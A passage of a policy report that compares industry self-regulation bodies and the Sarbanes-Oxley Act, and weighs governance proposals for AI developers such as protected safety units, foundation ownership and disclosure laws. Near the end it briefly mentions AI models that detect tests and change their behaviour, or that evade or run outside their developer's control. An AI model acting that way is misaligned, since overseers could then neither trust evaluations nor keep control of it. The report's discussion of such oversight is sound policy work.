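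Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the results to the association with its chief executive's signature. Nobody outside the company had to check them. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had not expelled anyone by 2000. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for this weak enforcement, because it limits how far competitors may punish each other.

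The programme nonetheless spread widely. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop count versions of it in 45 countries by 2000.

### Did members cut pollution faster?

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested Responsible Care against chemical plants' toxic releases, which American plants have had to report to the Environmental Protection Agency since 1987. It used the 1987–1996 reports from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were in the programme, and they owned about a third of the plants.

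They first weighted each chemical by its danger, measured by the smallest spill that companies must legally report. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally release in each branch of the industry and each year, and scored every plant by how far it was above or below that level. Finally, they compared how quickly members' and non-members' scores improved.

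Members started out dirtier than other companies of their size in the same branches, which makes sense if companies with the worst records had the most to gain from the programme's good name. Members then improved slightly more slowly than non-members, by about a ninth of the standard deviation of companies' yearly changes. This gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, but that stricter test relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss a real effect. The evidence suggests that membership did not speed up improvement, and more weakly that it slowed improvement.

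After 1990, non-members sped up their cuts in releases by about 11 percentage points a year, and members by only about two. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted releases still fell by nearly half over the period, and a trade association could have presented this as a success for its programme. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped by drawing critics' attention to the companies outside it. Lenox later attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

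The study's statistical models explain only a small part of the differences in companies' progress, and members may have looked dirtier because they reported their releases more honestly. The study also measured routine pollution rather than accidents like Bhopal.

In 2013 the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger published two papers on pollution and accidents in the years 1988–2001. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* they estimated that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted air pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* they found that membership reduced accidents by more than two-thirds. Both findings make sense if companies follow voluntary codes mainly where doing so serves their own interests. An explosion can kill a company's workers, wreck its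 plant and make the news, while a slow release of chemicals costs it very little.

The oil spill commission viewed Responsible Care more favourably, citing research that credits informal pressure from the executives of leading firms. Unlike the pollution studies, which measured whether the programme worked, that research explains how it might work.

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three problems with such programmes: poor performers join to hide among better companies, members promise more than they do, and outsiders enjoy the industry's improved reputation without paying for it. Responsible Care changed in ways that address some of these problems. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that a management system had replaced the old codes and that outsiders would verify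 a new security programme. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that, according to a federal report, the research had a direct role in the improvement.

### Offshore drilling's partial copy of INPO

On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and spilling about five million barrels of oil. The oil spill commission recommended that the industry create its own version of INPO and insisted that the new body be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API). API writes the industry's safety standards and is also its main lobbyist. For nearly two decades it had resisted a rule requiring companies to have a formal safety management system, and industry officials told the commission that API's standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator". INPO, by contrast, does not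 lobby or promote nuclear power.

In March 2011 API created the Center for Offshore Safety as one of its own units. It listed INPO and Responsible Care among its models, according to ISHN's *Petroleum industry to create center for offshore safety*. *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents* (2023) shows that API approves the Center's board members, charter and annual plans, and reviews its publications. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *COS names Williams as executive director*, the oil-services executive Chad Deaton said a year after the Center's creation that it had "lost its teeth". One of its board members replied that it had been quiet because it was building an auditing system.

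The Center accredits private audit firms and does not inspect rigs itself. Since 2015, every offshore operator has had to hire one of these firms to audit its safety system. The government's offshore regulator relies on these audits and has published little about the results. It seems to have punished companies over their safety systems mainly for missing paperwork or deadlines. Successive rounds of audits found most of the problems in the same areas, including safe work practices and the condition of equipment.

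In March 2021 the Center had 18 members, including only 11 of the roughly 60 offshore operators and three of the 17 drilling contractors. In 2016 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, called for an independent body that companies in the Gulf would have to join. The Center's director replied, "We'd love for everybody to be a member" (Oil & Gas Journal, *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety*).

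Even so, the National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) judged that the offshore industry managed its risks considerably better than in 2010, and credited both new government rules and the industry's own work. It noted that companies with two-thirds of offshore production take part in the Center. But it found too little data to estimate the risk of another disaster, and no visible, industry-wide commitment to a safety culture.

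Oil executives had reasons not to copy INPO exactly. Rigs move, their technology varies, and inspectors from another company might see trade secrets. The oil industry's fragmentation is a weaker reason, because nuclear companies also behaved like "independent baronies" before Three Mile Island.

### What made INPO stronger

| | INPO | Responsible Care, 1989–2000 | Center for Offshore Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
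| What one member's disaster costs the rest | Possibly their plants | Reputation | Reputation, and a temporary drilling ban in 2010 |
| Members | All reactor operators, 27 in 2007 | Up to about 160 of some 1,500 chemical companies | 18 companies in 2021, a minority of those offshore |
| Who checks | INPO's staff and rival companies' experts | Each member checks itself | Private auditors |
| Penalty | Higher premiums, loss of insurance, closure by the NRC | Expulsion, never used | Government enforcement, mostly over paperwork |
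| Separate from the industry's lobby | Yes | No | No |

In all three cases a disaster hurt the whole industry, so shared harm does not by itself produce a strong industry body. A small membership does not either, since the Center has fewer members than INPO and is weaker. Whether the dangerous companies are members matters more. INPO had every operator because a reactor owner could hardly manage without insurance, which depended on membership.

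INPO differs most clearly from the other two bodies in its inspections and penalties, which depend on each other. Insurers need reliable grades to charge bad plants more, and executives have little reason to fear a grade that carries no penalty. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company but do not compete with it. Their conclusion is reasonable but rests on very few cases, and the three bodies differ in several ways. Safer reactors also made more money, which helped INPO.

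### Which conditions hold among AI developers

Frontier AI developers are few, which should make agreement easier, but an American body would leave out some of the strongest, which are Chinese. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to its models' confidential workings, while the United States prefers to shield its companies from regulation.

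A disaster with one AI company's model might well lead governments to restrict all AI developers. But trouble that doesn't lead to such restrictions gives rivals an opportunity to win the company's customers and staff. Nuclear companies had less to gain from each other's failures, because government regulation limited competition between them.

Competition also makes INPO's style of inspection difficult. An engineer on loan from Google who spent two weeks inspecting OpenAI's training methods would take valuable secrets back to a competitor. Inspectors would therefore have to come from outside the industry, and hiring good ones would mean matching AI companies' pay, as INPO matches nuclear salaries. INPO could also compare plants by their emergency shutdowns, which were frequent in the 1980s and easy to count, but AI developers have not all agreed on an equivalent sign of danger.

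Penalties are the hardest condition to meet. An American developer does not need a federal licence to train a powerful model, so there is no licence to revoke, and it can operate without insurance against a catastrophe. The closest equivalent to the nuclear insurer is a supplier that every developer needs, such as a maker of advanced chips or a large cloud company. A supplier could refuse to serve a developer that failed its inspections. But Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Nvidia have invested in developers, and Google also competes with them, so these suppliers would be poor judges.

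Wilkinson and colleagues expect that serious international rules for AI may have to wait for a crisis, and find that reforms after a crisis work best when they can build on existing institutions. INPO's history supports this finding. The NRC was four years old when Three Mile Island melted down, and it already had the power to close a plant. An AI industry body founded the month after a disaster would have no such regulator behind it unless governments had already created one or did so in a hurry, as Congress did for company auditors in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act.

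## Sarbanes–Oxley after Enron and the dispute over laws made in a crisis

Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act less than eight months after the energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and President George W. Bush signed it on July 30, 2002. The Act created a regulator for company auditors and changed who sits on a board's audit committee, what executives must sign and what auditors may sell to their clients. Scholars have argued ever since about whether Congress can write a good law that fast. Because the Act applied to thousands of companies, they have far more evidence than anyone has about AI developers.

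### Enron, WorldCom and Congress

Enron's directors let its chief financial officer run private partnerships that did business with the company. The partnerships kept debts and losses out of Enron's accounts and made him rich. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, approved those accounts. In 2000 it earned more from Enron for consulting than for the audit, so it risked losing both contracts if it objected. Andersen also audited the telephone company WorldCom, which hid billions of dollars of running costs by recording them as investments. WorldCom's board had lent its chief executive hundreds of millions of dollars.

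The House of Representatives passed a fairly mild bill in April 2002. The Senate passed a stricter one only after WorldCom's fraud came out that summer. By then share prices were falling, elections were four months away, and the share of Americans with strong confidence in big business had dropped from 28% to 20% in a year. The accounting profession had lost most of its influence when Andersen's reputation collapsed, and House Republicans gave up their milder bill. Roberta Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, quotes Phil Gramm, a senator who reluctantly supported the law: "It's hard to argue logic in a feeding frenzy".

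### New duties for boards, executives and auditors

The Act requires every member of a listed company's audit committee to be independent, which means taking no money from the company except directors' fees. This committee now hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor, a job that boards could previously leave to management. Auditors may no longer sell many kinds of consulting to their audit clients.

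The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify that the company's reports contain no important misstatements. They must also certify that they have evaluated its internal controls, the procedures that prevent theft and error, such as a rule that whoever approves a payment cannot also send it. Knowingly signing a false certificate is a crime. Executives already signed the annual report and were liable for knowingly filing a false one, so the certificate mainly makes it harder for them to plead ignorance.

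Under section 404, managers must also report every year on whether the controls work, and section 404(b) requires the auditor to check them and publish an opinion. The Act does not prescribe particular controls. A company can keep a bad system as long as it tells investors, and some do. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan 2014), a review of more than 120 studies, cites one that followed 733 companies with serious weaknesses. Of these, 59% had fixed the problem after a year, but 30% still had not after three years.

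Before 2002, the auditors' main overseer was a part-time board that audit firms dominated. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit that registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects firms' work and punishes bad work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, appoints the PCAOB's five directors, only two of whom are auditors, and approves its budget, which is funded by compulsory fees. Audit firms have no vote at the PCAOB, unlike nuclear companies, which elect INPO's directors.

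### Romano's case against the Act

Romano, a professor at Yale Law School, argues that Congress did not design most of these governance rules with Enron in mind. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC in the 1990s, had spent years trying to stop auditors from selling consulting to their clients and settled for a partial ban in 2000. Stock exchanges had called for independent audit committees since 1999. Legislators need an answer within weeks of a scandal, so people who already have a proposal get it adopted, whether or not it fits the problem.

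Of the 16 studies of audit committees that Romano reviews, ten found no gain from complete independence, one had mixed results and five found a gain, though she considers three of those five unreliable. A few studies suggested that having a member with financial expertise mattered more, yet the Act made independence compulsory and only required companies to disclose whether they had an expert. Most studies of consulting by auditors found that it did not harm audits, and Coates and Srinivasan, who view the Act much more favorably, agree with her on this.

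The count of studies is less conclusive than it seems. Romano acknowledges that such studies cannot show cause, because companies that are already well run may choose different committees. Much of the research also appeared after Congress voted, though she thinks enough existed by 2002 to make legislators hesitate.

She would prefer to make the rules optional or leave them to the states. No state had adopted them, which she takes as a sign that there was no demand. That inference is doubtful because managers have a large say in where a company incorporates, so a state that imposed strict rules could lose companies even if investors liked the rules. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, suggests that the Act offended scholars partly because it rejected their belief that competition between states improves company law. He thought governance had improved, but conceded that the data on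 costs and benefits did not yet exist.

Romano also feared that the federal government would take over company law. This has not happened so far. Coates and Srinivasan report that of 1,293 Delaware court decisions between 2002 and 2012, only 15 mentioned the Act, and none held directors liable for breaching its standards.

### Should crisis laws expire?

Because Congress will act during a crisis, Romano proposes that emergency laws expire unless renewed. In 2005 she suggested that the SEC might review such a law after three or four years, but she doubted that an agency would recommend giving up its own powers and preferred an outside committee. In her later version, described in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis* (2018), the law would expire after five to six years. Congress would include criteria for evaluating the law in its text, and a panel of independent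 experts would apply them.

An expiry clause requires a law's supporters to assemble a majority to keep it, rather than requiring opponents to assemble one to repeal it. Romano wants such clauses because bad laws can otherwise last a very long time. Congress took more than sixty years to repeal the Glass–Steagall Act, a Depression-era banking law that she blames for much of the banking trouble of the 1980s.

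John Coffee of Columbia Law School expects the opposite problem, that reforms passed in a crisis will later be eroded. Investors are numerous, scattered and badly organised, while the financial industry is rich and always present. Coffee (2012) argues in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* that a crisis briefly gives ambitious politicians a reason to organise investors and pass a reform. Then the public loses interest, regulators apply the law half-heartedly, enforcement weakens, and eventually the legislature cuts the law back. He calls this the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Coffee (2018) found that the counterattack on the Dodd–Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, came much faster than those on earlier reforms.

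If Coffee is right, an expiry date on crisis laws would force reformers to win the same argument again in the years when they are weakest. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013) reports that he also objected that interest groups could capture the review. He accepts that crisis laws contain mistakes, but thinks the rollback that follows usually removes them quickly.

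Romano and Coffee both think financial reform rarely passes without a crisis, but they disagree about which error is more likely afterwards. Romano expects bad rules to survive because they are too hard to remove, while Coffee expects good rules to be weakened because nobody defends them. The Act's later history bears on this disagreement.

### What it cost

John Coates of Harvard Law School is the Act's best-known academic defender, but he and Srinivasan acknowledge that Section 404 was expensive at first. One estimate put the average first-year cost for the 1,000 largest companies at $5.9 million. Costs fell by 15–40% in the second year, and by about another quarter after the PCAOB simplified its auditing standard in 2007. By 2012, companies worth less than $10 billion paid an average of $350,000 for the auditor's opinion on their controls.

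The burden was always heavier for small companies. Peter Iliev compared companies just above and just below $75 million in market value, the threshold below which companies were exempt from Section 404. The rule raised audit fees by 86% in 2004, or about $528,000 for an average company worth $135 million, which is 0.4% of its value. When the SEC postponed the rule for small companies, their share prices rose, so investors apparently thought compliance cost more than it was worth.

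More recent figures are lower. The Government Accountability Office, which conducts audits for Congress, found a median rise of $219,000, or 13%, when a company lost its exemption, though its sample was only 98 companies (GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025)). Costs can be much higher for individual companies. The chief executive of Arcutis, a skin-treatment maker founded in 2016, told a House committee that it had spent $11 million on 404(b), according to Thomson Reuters' *House panel revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as smaller companies cite rising burdens*.

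### Did companies report more honestly?

Accounts became more reliable after 2002 on most measures, but the scandals had also frightened boards and auditors, so the Act was not the only cause. Iliev's comparison avoids much of this problem, at least for small companies, and those subject to section 404 reported their profits more cautiously. Auditors also became better at catching fraud, uncovering 24% of known cases, up from 6%. About half of the 1,233 small firms that audited listed companies left that market, and those that left tended to be the worse auditors.

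The warnings about weak controls have been less useful. Only about a third of the companies that later had to make an important correction to their accounts had disclosed a weakness beforehand. The Act was meant to get executives to report problems early, but the companies in this group that had done so were more likely to face lawsuits, SEC penalties and the loss of their managers than those that had not, perhaps because managers who had kept quiet could claim that they had not known.

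Nor did the Act prevent the next disaster. Bear Stearns received a clean audit report on January 28, 2008, and collapsed on March 14.

### Did it drive companies off the stock market?

From 2002 to 2004, 370 companies stopped filing public accounts without being bought out, compared with 114 from 1998 to 2001, a more than fourfold increase in the yearly rate. Most were small and doing badly, and their accounting was weaker than that of companies that kept filing. Some may have been frauds that investors were better off without.

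Small companies also went public less often, but this decline began in 2001, before the Act, and did not reverse when Congress exempted them from 404(b). Fewer small foreign companies listed in New York, and some chose London instead. The foreign companies that did list were larger, so the total value of new foreign listings rose. Even so, witnesses were still criticizing section 404(b) in testimony to the House in June 2025. Cunningham (2025) named it among the rules that deter listings, and Allen (2025) presented research suggesting that it reduces innovation at young companies.

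Coates and Srinivasan conclude that nobody can yet say whether the Act did more good than harm. One estimate they cite puts the cost of undiscovered fraud at about 3% of the value of American listed companies, or more than $500 billion. Preventing a hundredth of that would save investors roughly $5 billion, close to the $5.9 billion that the 1,000 largest companies would have spent in the first year at the average above. Nobody knows whether the Act prevented a hundredth of all fraud, a fifth or none, and people's views of the law mostly depend on how much they assume it prevented.

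### Correction or erosion

The auditor's check on internal controls has shrunk step by step:

| Date | Companies exempted from 404(b) |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Those with less than $75 million of shares in public hands |
| 2012 | Most newly listed companies, for up to five years |
| 2020 | Those with revenue under $100 million and less than $700 million of shares in public hands |
| May 2026 (proposed) | Those with less than $2 billion of shares in public hands, and all newly listed companies for five years |

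The SEC estimates that its 2026 proposal would put about 81% of reporting companies in the exempt group, though they make up only 6.5% of the market by value of publicly held shares (Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*).

The exemptions up to 2020 mostly went to the companies for which the evidence against the rule was strongest, although the pattern looks like Coffee's curve. In 2014–2016, about 2.5% of established exempt companies made an important correction to their accounts each year, compared with 2.7% of the medium-sized companies that still needed the auditor's check. Coffee's theory allows for useful adjustments of this kind to a rule.

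The five-year exemption for every new company is harder to defend. Recently listed companies that were already exempt had a correction rate of 4%, and the rule, though meant to spare small companies, would also cover very large ones. Anthropic, which listed in November 2026 at a value of more than $1 trillion, could go until about 2031 without an auditor's opinion on its controls if the SEC adopts the proposal unchanged.

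Accounting firms are defending the rule, though Coffee's theory does not obviously predict this. They are trying to save more than $400 million in fees that they could lose, according to Umesh (2026), *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, which cites the Financial Times. The Act gave a well-organised industry a reason to protect a rule that scattered investors might not have saved.

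The PCAOB has also survived, though more narrowly. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld most of its design. A proposal in Congress to fold it into the SEC was removed from a budget bill in June 2025, according to the consultancy Protiviti. A year later the PCAOB proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

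### Proposals written before the crisis

Romano's complaint depends less on haste than her article implies. She also criticizes the securities laws of the 1930s, which Congress passed after years of hearings, and doubts that their benefits have justified their costs. In both cases she objects to the content. If legislators in a crisis adopt whatever proposals are ready, the people who prepared them beforehand have more influence over the result than the legislators who vote on them. The studies that cast doubt on Levitt's ban were available, but nobody with a rival plan brought them to Congress.

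Lawmakers can also build flexibility into a law from the start. Congress left the details of the auditor's check to the PCAOB, which adopted its first standard in 2004 and replaced it in 2007 after companies complained about the cost. By contrast, the ban on loans to executives, which the Senate added without debate, is in the statute, so only Congress can repeal it. Delegation is not a complete answer to Coffee, because regulators who can easily repair a rule can also easily weaken it, as the SEC's 2026 proposal shows. But it allows mistakes to be corrected sooner than an expiry date five years away would, without putting the whole law at risk.

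An expiry review would also need evidence of the law's effects. Researchers learned most about section 404 by comparing companies on either side of the $75 million threshold, which Congress and the SEC had set to spare small companies, not to test the rule. Coates and Srinivasan recommend setting up such comparisons deliberately, as the SEC did in 2005 when it suspended some limits on short selling for every third company on a list of 3,000. A crisis plan for AI could not copy that method because there are only a handful of developers, so the evidence would have to come from differences that already exist between them. Romano could count 16 studies of audit committees because companies had been free to choose different kinds of committee before 2002.

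## Proposals for changing AI developers before a crisis

Auditors lost much of their consulting business after Enron because a ban had already been drafted. Several proposals for AI developers have also been worked out in detail, but few companies are willing to adopt them.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 51 experts, out of 92 invited, on 50 practices for laboratories trying to build AGI. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each practice. Almost all wanted laboratories to test models for dangerous abilities before release and to let outsiders audit them. Scrutiny by rival laboratories, which is how nuclear companies police each other through INPO, was among the least popular ideas. Schuett and two other researchers published a guide to designing AI ethics boards the same year.

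Boards have adopted little of this. In December 2025 *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found board-level oversight of risk at only three of 12 AI providers: OpenAI, the South Korean company Naver and, in a weaker form, Anthropic. Anthropic's board received safety reports but had no committee to study them, though it had one by October 2026. Anthropic was also the only provider with a clear oversight body outside its board. At most of the others, the chief executive still had wide discretion over whether to release a model. Approving of a practice in the 2023 survey, which the typical expert completed in 11 minutes, was much easier than giving somebody the power to stop a product.

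### Safety units the chief executive cannot dismiss

A board knows mostly what the staff tell it. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes how OpenAI handled safety warnings at the time. A Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to send a case to the company's leaders and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board. Members rotated every year, and no rule protected them from dismissal. If the team found a danger and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The directors therefore had to oversee the chief executive using information from people he had chosen.

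Caputo's remedy borrows from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the law lets a president remove them only for good reason. The bank funds itself from interest on government securities, so Congress cannot cut its budget to punish it. In an AI company, the board would ratify appointments to the safety teams, which would report directly to it. Team members would have similar protection from dismissal, and the company would set aside money for the teams that did not depend on its growth.

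A unit that reported to the directors would have addressed a failure at OpenAI by telling them which GPT-4 enhancements the safety committee had actually approved. Protection from dismissal might also have saved the AGI preparation team that the company dissolved in late 2024, or at least made the board vote on dissolving it.

A board could set up such a unit by resolution without asking its shareholders, but a later board could abolish it the same way. Writing the unit into the charter would make it last longer, but would require approval from whoever controls the shareholder vote, meaning the founders at Anthropic and Elon Musk at SpaceX. Google DeepMind would need Alphabet's consent for either option.

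Caputo concedes that protected units would slow decisions and take resources from products that could do a lot of good. Courts had also been turning against independent agencies since *Seila Law v. CFPB*, a 2020 Supreme Court case that let the president dismiss the head of a consumer protection agency at will. He replies that insulating an agency from an elected government needs a special justification because that government already serves the public. He argues that protected units in an AI company have this justification because the company's profits can conflict with public safety.

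Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, raise a harder problem: people whom nobody can dismiss may do too much. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a group of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their Unilever shares. In 2022 Unilever responded by overriding the directors and giving the Israeli licensee a permanent right to sell in Israel and the territories it controls, although the directors had said such sales were against their mission.

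A protected safety unit could fail in the same way. If it blocked a model on thin evidence and the researchers left for a competitor without such a unit, the competitor would build much the same model with less oversight. But the unit Caputo describes would have far less power than the Ben & Jerry's directors had, because it would only report and recommend, and the board would decide. A company could also adopt a safeguard that Fried and Reiter favor, a "kill switch" that lets a large majority remove the guardians. If dissolving the unit took three-quarters of the directors, a chief executive could not do it alone, but the board could still dissolve a unit that had lost its judgment.

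Pay is a harder problem. Safety researchers who hold company shares gain financially when a model ships, however well the rules protect their jobs. Caputo's separate fund could pay them in cash, but it would have to match rivals' share offers, which might be worth millions.

### Ownership by a foundation

In Denmark, a founder who wants a company to outlive the family often gives the shares irrevocably to a foundation, a nonprofit whose charter requires it to keep and develop the company and usually to give some of the dividends to good causes. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018) estimates that foundation-owned companies, including Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and the shipping firm Maersk, make up 70% of the Danish stock market by value. A state body, the Foundation Authority, must approve changes to a foundation's charter and any extraordinary business decision that could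 endanger its purpose. It can replace the foundation's board, though it rarely does, but cannot interfere in ordinary business. California, by comparison, gets notice of such changes at the OpenAI Foundation and has to go to court to stop them.

DeepMind and xAI both lost their special status because one owner could refuse or cancel it. A foundation cannot take its founder's money and later give the company back, which prevents that kind of reversal. The current shareholders must agree to the change, so a founder has to act while still holding enough shares to give away. DeepMind's founders lost the chance when they sold to Google in 2014. American tax law is another obstacle. Eldar and Ørberg explain in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* that a private foundation that keeps more than 20% of a business for too long faces a tax of up to 200% on the excess. Other kinds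 of charity face few limits, which is how the OpenAI Foundation can hold its stake.

*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen et al., 2018) estimated that 30% of foundation-owned companies in Denmark survive beyond 40 years, compared with 10% of other companies. It counted a company as gone if it closed or another firm absorbed it, so part of the difference comes from foundations' refusal to sell. That refusal is useful to anyone who wants a company's mission to survive.

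The raw survival gap overstates the effect of foundation ownership. Founders typically transfer their companies about 30 years after starting them, so companies that failed at five never had the chance to become foundation-owned. Thomsen and colleagues therefore also compared only companies that had reached 30. About 70% of the foundation-owned companies in this group survived to 60, compared with only 20% of the others. This comparison may still overstate the effect, because a company transferred to a foundation at 45 must have survived until then. Founders probably also choose foundation ownership for companies that are already stable.

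The evidence on performance is more mixed. The table lists the Danish studies in Thomsen's review alongside an international study, *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025).

| Companies studied | Period | How foundation-owned companies did |
|---|---|---|
| A sample of Denmark's 300 largest outside finance | 1982–92 | No significant difference in returns or sales growth |
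| 171 listed in Copenhagen, 20 of them foundation-controlled | 1996–99 | As well as the others |
| Danish and Swedish, listed and unlisted | 2003–09 | Listed ones more profitable than their peers, unlisted ones less; slower growth |
| All Danish foundation-owned companies | 2000–12 | Lower returns and growth overall, but large ones beat other large companies |
| Listed companies worldwide | 2001–20 | At least as profitable as their peers |

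Large companies seem to do well under foundation ownership and small ones badly. Schröder and Thomsen conclude only that the form is competitive when a founder chooses it, not that it is superior. Danish enterprise foundations, including Carlsberg's and Novo Nordisk's, paid for the research. Writing for the Carlsberg Foundation, Thomsen advises treating the findings with caution because few scholars study the subject and perhaps 4,300 independent companies of this kind exist worldwide.

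None of these studies measured whether foundation ownership makes a dangerous product safer. Eldar and Ørberg distinguish between companies that a nonprofit owns for income and companies that it controls to shape what they do. Novo Nordisk, Rolex and Ikea are in the first group. They compete much like any other business, and their foundations spend the profits. OpenAI was in the second group before 2025, and Eldar and Ørberg see its restructuring as an apparent shift toward the Danish pattern, with uncapped investor profits and a large grant-giving programme. The Danish record is therefore good reason to expect that the OpenAI Foundation could hold on to its company for decades, but much weaker reason to expect that it would hold back a dangerous model.

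The biggest obstacle to foundation ownership is an AI developer's need for money. Danish foundation-owned companies tend to grow slowly, and Thomsen and colleagues think the form suits companies that can pay for much of their own expansion, which OpenAI is far from able to do. Developers can get around this by separating control from funding, as OpenAI did with its Foundation's Class N stock. Danish institutions have refused to buy new shares with weak voting rights, but investors in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have bought tens of billions of dollars' worth.

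That solution raises Fried and Reiter's complaint again, because the foundation then risks mainly other people's money. Fried told Fortune that OpenAI's current directors are not "really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023", though he does not expect them to do "anything crazy" soon. Eldar and Ørberg have the opposite worry, that investors will gradually weaken the mission. They would require a nonprofit with a social mission to be independent of the subsidiary's investors, which they think matters more than independence from its founders, and they would have someone certify and monitor its social effects. As far as outsiders know, the OpenAI Foundation has not stopped any product, so Eldar and Ørberg's worry looks more urgent.

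### Enforcement from outside

Outsiders cannot enforce a company's rules if they have not read them. Anthropic could have published its trust agreement and its Voting Agreement well before its listing, needing permission only from the other parties. American securities law requires companies that list their shares to disclose contracts that matter to investors. Listing therefore makes some of these rules public, but private developers have no such duty.

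New York will soon require a little more. The state's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of frontier models, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer must have a current disclosure statement to develop or operate a frontier model in the state. It must renew the statement every two years and whenever the model changes owners. AI Law Wiki reports that a privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more.

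A list of owners would name Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation but would probably miss the arrangements that most need explaining. Mira Murati reportedly holds an extra board vote at Thinking Machines, which is not an ownership stake. Anthropic's trust elects most of the company's directors through a single share that is not an ownership stake in any financial sense. A more useful disclosure would state who can appoint and remove each director, include the contracts that grant those powers, and give the company's legal form, which xAI changed without the public noticing.

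California has gone further in requiring companies to inform their directors. The California Legislature's *SB 53*, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report a catastrophic risk. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must tell the person who made the report each month what it is doing about the problem, and must give its officers and directors a quarterly summary of the reports and its responses. Any officer or director accused in a report is excluded from receiving the summary.

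If this law had existed in 2023, a safety complaint about OpenAI's chief executive would have gone to the other directors without passing through him. The main advantage of putting these requirements in a statute is that companies did not have to agree to them.

However, the duty covers only catastrophic risks and breaches of the law, so complaints about Altman's management would not have qualified. A quarterly summary can also arrive after a company has released the model in question. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* gives the law a mixed assessment, partly because only select employees can use the channel to report catastrophic risks. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that people also need protection when they warn about lawful federal activity. The law might not cover an engineer who warns about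 a legal military use of a model, for example. Some employees will go to the state instead, and Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* points out that officials must then be able to test claims such as whether a model has evaded its developer's control. California's attorney general has said the office is hiring an AI expert.

All these measures assume that information helps. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, doubts that it always will. A court can understand a simple sentencing program once its owner reveals how it works, but recent AI models can detect a test and change their behaviour, so even full access may not show an overseer how a model would behave outside the test. Rost compared six oversight arrangements, was the only person to rate them, and offers the resulting pattern as a hypothesis. The concern may well be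 right about safety reports, but it applies much less to publishing voting agreements, because a contract about who elects the directors is equally clear however capable the company's model is.

### Plans agreed before they are needed

Wilkinson and colleagues, in a March 2026 Chatham House paper, want governments to draft their response to an AI crisis before it happens. Their example is the Kigali Amendment, a 2016 treaty amendment to phase out hydrofluorocarbons, which are gases used in refrigerators. American officials had a full draft years before countries were willing to sign, which is one reason the amendment could be adopted fairly quickly once they were.

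They recommend that anyone preparing such a draft settle its scope and main obligations beforehand, write the rest as separate parts that a government can choose from to suit the crisis, and rely where possible on existing enforcement bodies. They also want governments to define the events that would trigger emergency powers, and to let courts review how officials use them. They cite the Covid-19 pandemic as a warning. It was easily large enough to force cooperation, but the World Health Organization had no power to compel anyone, and governments argued about the origin of the disease and competed for vaccines.

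For companies they recommend emergency lines to governments, "kill switches" that can pause a model quickly, and shared protocols that would hold even between competitors. They admit that companies are unlikely to agree on such protocols at present. They do not discuss how a company should govern itself through a crisis, but the same method works there, and the failures at OpenAI and Stability AI suggest what to put in it:

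- A list of events that start the plan, with numbers where possible. Examples are a model running outside the company's control, the dismissal of the chief executive, less than six months of cash, or a threat by a third of the researchers to resign.
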